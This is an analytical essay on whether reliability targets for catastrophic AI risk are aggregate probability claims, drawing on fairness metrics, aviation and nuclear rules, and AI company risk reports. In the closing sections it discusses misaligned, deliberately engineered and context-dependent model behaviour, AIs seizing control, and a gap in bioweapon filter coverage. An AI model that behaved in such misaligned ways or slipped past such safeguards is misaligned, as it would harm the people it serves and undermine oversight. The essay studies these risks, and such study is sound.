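# Are Reliability Targets for Catastrophic AI Risk Aggregate Probability Claims?

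## The dispute and the four kinds of claim

A reliability target is an upper limit that a regulator or company sets, as a condition of use, on how often a system may fail or on the probability that it fails. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. More recently, researchers have proposed similar limits for AI systems that might contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a harm so large and irreversible that a single occurrence is intolerable. It is disputed whether such limits suit catastrophes at all. A failure rate is an aggregate claim, which describes the average or total over a population of cases but establishes nothing certain about any one case. Research on the fairness of AI systems relies heavily on aggregate claims, but many people who work on catastrophic AI risk think their problem requires assurance that a disastrous failure will not happen even once.

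A standard fairness metric shows what the aggregate side looks like. A classifier's false-positive rate for a group is the share of that group's true negatives that it wrongly flags, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists the gap between two groups' rates among the usual measures of group fairness. With $\hat{Y}=1$ for a flag, $Y=0$ for a true negative and $S$ for the group, the gap is

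$$\left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=0) \right|.$$

The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a large gap of this kind. The laboratory tested the software that British police use to search custody photographs, which they do about 25,000 times a month according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A false positive occurs when a search for somebody who is not in the database returns a face scoring above the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The figures also depend on how finely the groups are divided, since the rate among Black subjects was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

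The demand from the catastrophic-risk side sounds different. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, says the field's mission is to ensure "that catastrophic failures never occur". Navaie argues that a 99.9% success rate would count as excellent in most of AI, but in alignment (the work of keeping highly capable systems' behaviour compatible with human values) the remaining 0.1% could include an existential catastrophe. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) calls average-case analysis "a dangerous comfort" where one failure could be that bad. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, traces the demand to a testing problem. Developers cannot directly check whether an AI would turn down a real chance to seize control without giving it that chance, and they get no second try after a full loss of control. Navaie contrasts alignment with mainstream AI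 research in general. The contrast applies to fairness research because its usual metrics are also averages.

### Rates and expected harm

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as a flight-hour, a request or a deployment. It always refers to an operating distribution, which is the mix of inputs and situations a system meets in actual use. The rate can change when that mix changes, even if the system stays the same.

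Expected harm also accounts for severity. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use it to set limits for catastrophic misuse in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each route to an attack, they multiply the expected number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. They then subtract the figure for a world without the AI system and add the results across routes. Suppose a route sees 1,000 attempts a year, one in a hundred succeeds and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. One attempt a year with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 billion of damage has the same expected harm, and much of the dispute is about whether those two situations deserve the same treatment.

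"Not even once" can also be stated in terms of rates. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a rate of one failure per million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same point about scale: a very small failure rate can still produce many failures when people use a system millions of times. So a rate that looks negligible per request can be far too high over a year of use, but on this arithmetic the remedy is a smaller rate.

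### Four claims of increasing strictness

Let $x$ be an input and $p(x)$ the probability that the system fails on it. This probability can lie between 0 and 1 because a language model normally draws its output at random, so the same request can go well one time and badly the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a query which a model mostly refuses can still occasionally produce useful instructions for causing harm if it is sampled enough times. Let $D$ be the operating distribution, $D_k$ the mix of inputs within group $k$, and $\varepsilon$ the stated limit.

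| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case claim | The failure probability, averaged over the operating distribution, is at most the limit | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,p(x) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Worst-group claim | The average failure probability within every listed group is at most the limit | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\,p(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every $k$ |
| Per-input bound | For every possible input, the probability of failure on that input is at most the limit | $p(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$ |
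| No-failure claim | No possible input makes the system fail | $p(x) = 0$ for every $x$ |

If the limit is the same throughout, each claim implies the one above it in the table. If the system never fails on any input, its failure probability on every input is below any positive limit. If the probability is below the limit on every input, its average within any group is also below the limit. If every group's average is below the limit, the overall average is too, because it is a weighted mean of the group averages.

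That last step needs the groups to cover all users without overlapping. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) allows overlapping groups, and then the step can fail. Suppose 45% of requests come from users in group 1 only, 45% from users in group 2 only and 10% from users in both. If the system fails on one in 1,000 requests from users in only one group and never fails for users in both, each group's failure rate is about 8.2 in 10,000, but the overall rate is 9 in 10,000. The step holds if the list contains a set of groups that includes every user exactly once, as a list by race, gender and age does when every user falls into exactly one age band.

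None of these implications holds in reverse. Suppose a company receives a million requests, with 900,000 from group A and 100,000 from group B, and expects 90 failures in group A and 50 in group B. The failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for group A, 5 in 10,000 for group B, and 1.4 in 10,000 overall. One request in group B has a failure probability of 0.9, the highest of any request. If the company promises at most 2 failures in 10,000, it meets that limit on average but not for the worst group. If it promises at most 10 in 10,000, it meets the limit both on average and for the worst group, but the worst request exceeds it by a factor of 900. The no-failure claim is false whatever limit the company sets.

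The bad request barely changes the aggregate rates. Without it, the overall rate would be 1.39 in 10,000 instead of 1.4, and group B's would be 4.9 instead of 5. An auditor who knew both rates exactly could not tell from them that the request exists.

The claims also differ in how much the operating distribution can change before they stop holding. If group B grows from a tenth of all requests to half, the average-case figure rises from 1.4 to 3 in 10,000. Changes in the groups' shares alone can never raise it above 5 in 10,000, because the worst possible mix is entirely group B. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the general form of this result and explains why it is useful in medicine, where the shares in training data reflect which tests doctors happened to order, and practice changes. But a worst-group claim gives no protection against a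 change *within* a group, such as users in group B sending the bad request more often. The per-input bound still holds after such a change because it does not depend on the distribution.

A per-input claim still only bounds a probability. If that probability stays above zero, someone who can keep trying, with a fresh random output each time, will eventually get a failure. Only the no-failure claim rules this out, and testing alone can hardly establish it. For example, at a match threshold of 0.9, the National Physical Laboratory saw no false positives in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. This observed rate of zero does not rule out a photograph that would produce a false match every time.

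### The objection: a difference in degree

The case against a sharp contrast between the two fields runs as follows.

1. Targets for catastrophic AI risk are failure probabilities over many cases, or expected harms.
2. Fairness research has worst-case criteria of its own.
3. So the two fields differ in degree, in how strict a limit they set and how much they weigh the tail, and not in kind.

The premise about catastrophic-risk targets has good support. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm, and cite as a model the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a stack of techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If ten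 techniques in such a stack fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. Jones and colleagues write that "even a single failure can be catastrophic", but they too express the risk as a probability, that at least one of $n$ queries from an assumed distribution produces the bad behaviour. Navaie calls a non-zero rate of catastrophic failure "presumptively unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise", which leaves room for a rate that analysis shows to be acceptable.

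The contrast was about what the problem requires, but this evidence only covers what people write down. A field can state its targets as probabilities because it inherited that notation. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and advise companies to decide mainly by what a model can do, giving risk thresholds a secondary role.

The premise about fairness is true, but its usual support, minimax fairness, does not provide a per-input bound. Minimax fairness chooses the model whose worst-off group has the lowest error. This criterion concerns the largest of several group average errors, so it belongs with the worst-group claim. A system can satisfy it and still fail nine times in ten on a particular request.

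The objection also relies on an unstated assumption that the claims lie on a single scale along which one can move gradually. Without it, two fields could share all four kinds of claim and still differ in kind, if the claims that one field can accept are useless to the other. Work on robustness lends the assumption some plausibility. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trained image classifiers to withstand most small disturbances of an input instead of all of them, and placed the method on a spectrum from average-case to worst-case performance. The proportion of disturbances a classifier must withstand can be raised gradually, but the other side would deny that going from nearly all to all is just one more step of the same kind.

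Published arguments related to the objection make a broader case. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds "significant continuities between catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks from AI", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, identify research problems that AI ethics and AI safety share. Both papers bear on whether the two communities should work together, which the communities could do even if their claims about failure had quite different forms.

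### The reply: a difference in kind

The opposing argument starts from what a rate presupposes.

1. A failure rate needs a stable operating distribution and repeated trials.
2. An adaptive adversary, an opponent who chooses what to do after learning about the system and its defences, removes the stable distribution.
3. A catastrophe that can happen only once removes the repeated trials.
4. So for such catastrophes, tools built on rates fail in kind, and more data or a stricter limit would not rescue them.

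Navaie comes closest to stating this in print. He uses aviation's one-in-a-billion figure only as a "motivating analogy", because alignment has no actuarial base rates, no stationary dynamics and no well-defined list of ways to fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, make a similar complaint about probabilistic risk assessment, in which nuclear engineers split an accident into smaller events and combine their probabilities. The method assumes that analysts can specify most failure modes in advance, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings.

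In the worked example, suppose an opponent discovers the request that fails with probability 0.9 and sends it 1,000 times among the next million. Expected failures rise from 140 to about 1,040, although the system has not changed. The old figure was correct for the old mix of requests but does not apply to the new one. This problem affects only claims that average over a distribution. A per-input bound would still have held for the opponent's request, so the adversary premise supports moving to a stricter kind of claim, which still contains a probability.

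The requirement of repeated trials assumes that probability is a long-run frequency. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), for example, defines the probability that an image classifier's prediction survives random disturbance as the limiting relative frequency over infinitely many independent trials. On this reading, an event that can happen at most once has no probability of its own. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can assign the event a probability, but must then explain where the number comes from.

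The reply also does not establish that safety requires the no-failure claim. Carlsmith, who takes the lack of a second try seriously, points out that an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on arbitrary ones. This weaker requirement makes the operating distribution relevant again, because someone must judge which inputs the AI will meet.

### Three tests for a difference in kind

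"Rates do not work here" can mean several things, and the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different meanings in mind. Three questions distinguish these meanings.

1. Is the rate undefined?
2. Is the rate well defined but impossible to estimate?
3. Can people estimate the rate, although it is not what the decision needs?

A rate is undefined when there is no population of cases to average over. One possible example is the failure rate on whatever requests an opponent will choose after studying the defences, because the distribution of those requests depends on a choice that nobody has made yet. If catastrophic risk is undefined in this way, the reply succeeds, because a target would have no quantity to limit. But a rate is rarely undefined in this sense, because anyone willing to put probabilities on the opponent's choices has a distribution to average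 over.

The question of estimation concerns evidence. Navaie's complaint about missing base rates belongs here, while the complaint about shifting dynamics belongs with the question of definition. A claim can fail the estimation test in degree or in kind. If a developer would need a thousand times more testing than it can afford, the obstacle is cost, which fairness auditors face in a milder form when they study small groups. The failure is one of kind if the only informative trial is the catastrophe itself, because no budget could overcome that obstacle.

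The question about decisions is easy to overlook because a rate can pass the other two questions and still mislead. Two systems might each handle a million requests with a failure rate of 1.4 in 10,000. In the first, failures are independent, and about 140 scattered requests go wrong. The second is subject to a common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes everything fail together, so all million requests go wrong with probability 1.4 in 10,000 and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is 140 in both. A society that can absorb 140 scattered failures but could not recover from a million at once has good reason to treat the systems differently, but the rate provides no basis for doing so because it is the same for both.

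Expected harm can fix this particular case if one assigns the simultaneous failure far more than a million times the harm of a single one. An aggregate figure may therefore still work, but it would be expected harm rather than the failure rate. This doesn't help people who hold that we should not trade off some harms at any probability. Jackson and colleagues trace that position to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit a risk instead of managing it. The question does not arise in what Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines as low-stakes situations, where people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. An average is enough for the decision in those situations. Christiano calls the rest of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes", and adds that nobody yet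 knows quite how to formulate it.

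## Reliability targets in aviation and nuclear safety

The premise that catastrophic-risk targets are failure probabilities gets much of its credibility from aviation and nuclear power. How much these industries support the objection depends on what their numbers cover and what else their regulators require.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the limit in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety rule for aircraft systems. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Every catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which in a numerical analysis means an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight-hour or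 less. The FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to $3 \times 10^{-9}$ per flight-hour as "on the order of" $10^{-9}$.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, not to the accident rate of the whole aircraft, and it covers only systems and equipment. Other rules cover the main structure and the aircraft's handling. Engineers must consider lightning and bird strikes in combination with failures, but the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage. Engineers also do not assign probabilities to pilots' mistakes, because the FAA does not think anyone can currently quantify them. Emergency evacuation equipment is exempt because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the relevant probabilities. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for it instead.

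The averaging is part of the definition:

$$\text{average probability per flight-hour} = \frac{\text{predicted occurrences over the life of all aircraft of the type}}{\text{total flight-hours of all those aircraft}}$$

This limit is an aggregate claim, so one aircraft can run a much higher risk than another of the same type, or a higher risk on one flight than on the next, without breaching it. The FAA restricts the averaging for failures that matter only during a particular phase of flight, such as landing. Engineers must calculate the probability of such a failure per flight and treat the flight as one hour long. Otherwise, a landing failure on a ten-hour flight could be ten times as likely per landing and still comply.

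The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

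$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same final step and reports that the European regulator plans to apply the result to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. Of the three inputs, the first is an accident rate, the second was a rough estimate, and the third was an assumption that made the paperwork manageable. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach three times the original ceiling. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft certified under it and its accompanying rules have had an acceptable safety record.

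If a popular aircraft type has 5,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, the fleet flies 15 million hours a year. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.015 times a year, or about once in 67 years. If there were 100 such conditions, the fleet would suffer 1.5 catastrophic events a year and 30 over its life.

Those results are hard to reconcile with the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the condition to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. Even a single failure condition at the numerical limit has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in this fleet's life, so for a large fleet the limit is less strict than the verbal definition. The FAA gives the verbal definition priority, and a manufacturer that meets the numerical limit still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure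 condition can occur.

### Risk of death near a nuclear site

British nuclear limits apply to the risk a person faces rather than to how often a machine fails. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets them out in a draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The framework covers risks from all sources, and ONR uses the same two figures for an individual's risk of death from radiation accidents at a site.

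To estimate that risk, analysts imagine a person at a particular place near the site. For each possible accident they multiply its expected frequency by the probability that it would kill that person, allowing for wind and weather, and then they add up the results:

$$R = \sum_i f_i \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{accident } i).$$

Suppose one accident is expected once in 1,000 years and would kill the person with probability 1 in 1,000. A second is expected once in 100,000 years and would kill the person with probability 1 in 10. Each adds 1 in a million to the person's annual risk of death, so the total is 2 in a million, slightly above the lower boundary. The two accidents count equally in the sum, although the second is far more deadly.

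If a fleet had ten sites with 10,000 neighbours each, all at the same risk, an average of 10 of the 100,000 neighbours would die each year at the upper boundary and one every ten years at the lower boundary. In practice deaths would be clustered, since a plant could run for centuries without killing anyone and then kill many people at once. ONR therefore has a separate, stricter limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

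These limits are aggregate claims about accidents and weather, but they don't average over people. ONR requires that "no individual bears an unacceptable risk of harm", so an operator cannot offset a high risk to its nearest neighbours with a low risk to people further away. The limit therefore resembles a worst-group claim, with the people at each location as a group. ONR also tells its inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on averaging risk over time. For example, two weeks at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would add only about 4 in 100,000 to the year's total, but the risk during those weeks would be ten times the upper limit.

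The figures are less binding than the word "limit" suggests. ONR's framework has no legal status, and an existing plant above the upper boundary may continue to operate if its owner can show that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term. In its consultation document (2026), ONR proposes replacing the term "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" and tells inspectors not to seek further improvements once a plant is below the lower figure. The draft would replace the 2014 edition, which was revised in 2020. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected publication date.

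The framework may change again, because ONR intends to update it after a government panel reports on how the nuclear sector applies the idea of tolerable risk. The panel was due to report by June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that government clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

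### Average probability of failure on demand

Some safety equipment, such as a valve that must shut off gas when the pressure gets too high, sits idle until an emergency. Its reliability is better measured by how likely it is to work when needed than by its failure rate per hour of use. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, therefore limits the average probability of dangerous failure on demand. The strictest of its four levels requires an average below 1 in 10,000.

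The average is over time. A hidden fault can develop at any moment after a test and stays in place until the next test reveals it, so the probability that the device has failed rises between tests. For a device with a constant rate $\lambda$ of hidden dangerous faults and a test every $T$ hours,

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

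A valve that develops two such faults per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) has an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.9%, which satisfies a limit of 1%. But the probability rises from near zero just after a test to about 1.7% just before the next one, and it exceeds 1% for the last five months of the year. The average is a fair description of the risk only if emergencies are equally likely throughout the year.

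Multiplying averages of this kind can also understate the probability that components fail together. If an engineer installs two of these valves and tests both on the same day, multiplying their averages gives a joint failure probability of about 0.8 in 10,000. The correct average is about a third higher, roughly 1 in 10,000, because both valves are least reliable at the same time. This happens even though a fault in one valve does not cause a fault in the other.

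### The rule against single failures

Regulators impose other requirements alongside each of these numbers. US law, for example, adds a second condition to the one-in-a-billion limit. Under the aircraft wiring rule, *System safety* in the Code of Federal Regulations, each catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must be one that "does not result from a single failure". The main rule for aircraft systems contains the same two requirements.

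A low probability of failure does not excuse a manufacturer from the second requirement. When the FAA revised its rules in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked it to exempt single failures shown to be extremely improbable from a related rule, on systems that affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. The FAA refused, writing that single failures "should be assumed to occur regardless of probability" and that leaving them out would reduce safety. A design in which the failure of one part would bring down the aircraft is therefore generally unacceptable, even if the manufacturer calculates that the part fails once in a trillion hours.

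One reason for such a rule is that engineers usually reach one in a billion by multiplying larger probabilities. Suppose a system has two channels, each with a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.9 in a billion, which is within the limit. But if they share a power supply that fails once in ten million hours, the chance of losing both is about 100 times the limit. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, so the rule also covers common-cause failures.

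The rule has exceptions. Engineers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, and the FAA adds that "probabilistic methods may not be used in making this assessment". Another exception does depend on probability, because a manufacturer need not assume that a single failure coincides with weather or operating conditions whose probability is extremely remote.

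The single-failure rule is like the no-failure claims over restricted sets of inputs discussed earlier, but it applies to faults. It requires that no single fault cause a catastrophe by itself. If a sensor fails ten times as often as its maker predicted, this claim is still true, while a calculated failure rate would have to change. The rule does not protect against two independent faults, which the probability limit covers instead.

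The rule also depends on engineers recognising which faults could be catastrophic. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the crashes as an "egregious" case in which the likelihood and hazards of a single sensor fault "were not dealt with". The crashes suggest that the rule addresses a real danger, but that having it in the regulations is not enough to prevent such accidents.

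The 2024 revision added a requirement for pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 has a hidden fault, and each of those aircraft has a one-in-a-million chance per flight-hour of a second failure that would destroy it. The average risk across the fleet is then one in a billion per flight-hour, but passengers on the affected aircraft face 1,000 times that risk. The FAA now limits both the probability that the hidden fault is present and the remaining risk on an aircraft that has it. The limit on remaining risk works like a worst-group claim about the affected aircraft.

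### Software errors

Software does not wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight in every aircraft that carries the software, and it causes trouble whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The FAA accordingly says that errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, can cause failures but are not failures themselves. It applies its numerical limits only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard.

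Engineers can test simple systems exhaustively for errors. For complex systems, they may be unable to list every possible state, or may need impractically many tests. The FAA then accepts development assurance, which means planned checks on how engineers write requirements, design the system and verify the result. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous these checks must be.

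DO-178, the industry standard for aircraft software, has five levels, ranging from Level E, for software whose malfunction would not affect safety, to Level A, for software whose malfunction could cause a catastrophe. At Level A, developers must show, among other things, that their tests exercise each condition in every decision in the code and that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. Level A specifies the work developers must do and does not correspond to any failure rate.

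This approach seems to have worked well for the part of the problem it addresses. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents that did occur to errors in the requirements. More testing against the same requirements would not fix such errors. Their account is a summary by two experienced specialists, not a statistical study, but it suggests that an industry can make a component very reliable without assigning it a failure probability.

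### The nuclear design basis

Nuclear regulators also have a requirement that is not a rate. A plant's design basis is the set of worst-case events it must withstand, such as an earthquake of a given strength or the rupture of a main coolant pipe. For each event, engineers make pessimistic assumptions about the state of the plant and show that the safety systems would still keep it under control. A plant that cannot withstand one of the listed events does not meet the requirement, however unlikely that event is.

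Probability still helps determine which events are on the list. In British practice, for example, a plant must withstand natural hazards of the severity expected about once in 10,000 years. "Worst case" therefore means the worst case that the designers chose to include. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operator had assessed the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the tsunami that struck reached about 14. ONR expects operators to plan for such events through defence in depth, a series of safeguards that should be independent of one another where possible. The third of its five levels covers control of faults within the design basis, the fourth covers severe accidents beyond it, and the fifth covers the emergency response to a release of radiation.

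For the worst accidents, ONR comes close to demanding that a catastrophe never happen. Its draft requires operators to demonstrate that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material. Operators can show that the sequence is physically impossible, for instance because the site holds too little radioactive material. That would be a no-failure claim based on physics rather than on a long run of successful tests. Alternatively, they can show with a high degree of confidence that the design makes the sequence extremely unlikely. For this, ONR wants both evidence of very low frequencies and a separate argument that does not depend on probabilities.

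### Consequences for the first premise

The objection's first premise is correct about the form of these targets, since the aviation, nuclear and safety-equipment limits are all averages. Regulators have applied such limits to events that kill many people, so it is coherent to state a target for a catastrophe as a probability.

But aviation is a poor example for the objection's further claim that the two fields differ only in degree. The FAA forbids certain single failures regardless of their probability, so a manufacturer cannot comply by making them less likely. Aviation does not support a demand for no failures at all either, because the FAA accepts that two independent faults may destroy an aircraft if the combination is rare enough. A proposal to use one in a billion as a target for AI would therefore need to specify what would replace the single-failure rule and the development requirements,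 since the safety record that makes the number attractive comes from using all three together.

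## Stated probabilities and expected harm in AI risk reports

A reliability target is a condition of use, so the best evidence for the objection's first premise would come from the companies that release AI systems and their regulators. Their documents usually describe risk as the probability and severity of harm, as the premise implies. But the limits that companies act on mostly concern what a model can do. Anthropic also rates the risk of a catastrophe in words such as "low".

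### Limits on risk and limits on capability

In an example risk threshold from Koessler and colleagues, an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that criminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. They leave both amounts blank. The rule is an aggregate claim because it limits the change in a probability that covers everything criminals might attempt.

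A usable version would also need to specify a time period and precise units. In another of their examples, a company accepts "a 0.01% increase" in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. An increase of 0.01 percentage points would raise a 1% risk to 1.01%, which is 100 times the increase from a relative change of 0.01%, which would raise it to only 1.0001%.

A threshold can pair one likelihood with one severity, or it can set several such pairs. Koessler and colleagues think several pairs are much more common in other industries. Setting several pairs helps with common-cause failures. In the earlier example, two systems each handled a million requests with 140 expected failures, but one system's failures would all happen at once. Suppose a regulator adds a second limit that the probability of more than 1,000 failures must be at most one in a million. The system with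 scattered failures easily meets this limit. The other exceeds it by a factor of 140, because it has a 1.4 in 10,000 chance of a million failures. Both limits are statements of probability, so a regulator can treat mass failures as a special case without giving up aggregate claims.

A risk threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also leaves the company free to replace its safety measures when better ones appear. Besides the unreliability of the estimates, Koessler and colleagues note that someone must weigh the harms against the benefits and that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. That incentive could cancel much of the restraint a threshold provides, since a company under pressure can adjust the estimate instead of the limit. Aviation has a partial remedy because the FAA does not accept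 a calculated probability that experience contradicts, but nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

Koessler and colleagues (2024) found that companies with thresholds had defined them by capability. A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before the company has to consider further safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), its rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes one for AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

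That threshold contains no probability of harm, but a company could derive one like it from a probability. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies first choose a limit on risk, then model how capabilities lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. A threshold derived this way would be a reliability target in another form. If a company sets a threshold only because it judges that a capability looks dangerous, the threshold is not based on a failure probability to which the objection could apply.

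Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, but this advantage may be shrinking. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In April it reworded the newer threshold because readers could not tell whether it referred to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers.

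Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For certain severe risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may add estimates of risk. The Code separately requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it accepts words such as "moderate" for this. A company can therefore comply by setting measurable limits on capability and estimating risk only in words.

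An estimate of total risk also requires a list of the ways harm could arise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. It also reports that planners in other fields supplement their criteria for acceptable risk with safety goals, such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". This goal resembles aviation's rule against single failures. A capability threshold does not serve the same purpose, because it determines when a company must add safeguards but not whether one broken safeguard could lead to a catastrophe.

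### Expected harm in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's risk reports come closer than most of these proposals to stating an expected harm for actual models. Anthropic says they "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section has the most explicit structure.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) defines this risk as the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm from misaligned computations by the models it covers, mainly Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Under the definition that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable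 or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. The definition excludes honest mistakes.

Anthropic then divides the risk by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is a type that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a broad range of inputs, so the company would expect to see it in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would arise only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. It resembles the single request with a failure probability of 0.9 that barely changed the average failure rate. For each type $j$, Anthropic multiplies three factors and adds the results:

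$$R = \sum_j P_j \times H_j \times U_j.$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability that the misalignment occurs, $H_j$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_j$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Two further terms cover harm by routes Anthropic has not listed and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered. Anthropic rates the main terms in words.

| Type of misalignment | Probability and harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
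|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely, with no separate rating for harm | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

No individual risk can be negative, so the total risk is at least as large as the largest one. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz points out that the overall rating therefore cannot be better than low. But we cannot tell from these verbal ratings whether several low risks add up to a low risk or to something worse.

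The total also depends on what probability each phrase stands for. US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5% to 20%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything up to 10%. Suppose unknown pervasive misalignment would have a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and safeguards would prevent half of this harm. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000, the expected number of catastrophes from this source is 5 in 100,000. If it means 5%, the figure is 250 in 100,000, or 50 times higher. A regulator might accept the first figure and reject the second, though both are compatible with the same wording.

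The share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent is also an average, and it can hide a badly protected group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example from the August report's section on weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats. If a company's filters cover 99% of its traffic and block 95% of the dangerous requests they see, and dangerous requests are spread evenly, the company blocks about 94% of them overall but none in the uncovered 1%. A separate figure for each group of users would reveal the gap, as it does for false-positive rates in fairness audits.

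### The change from "very low" to "low"

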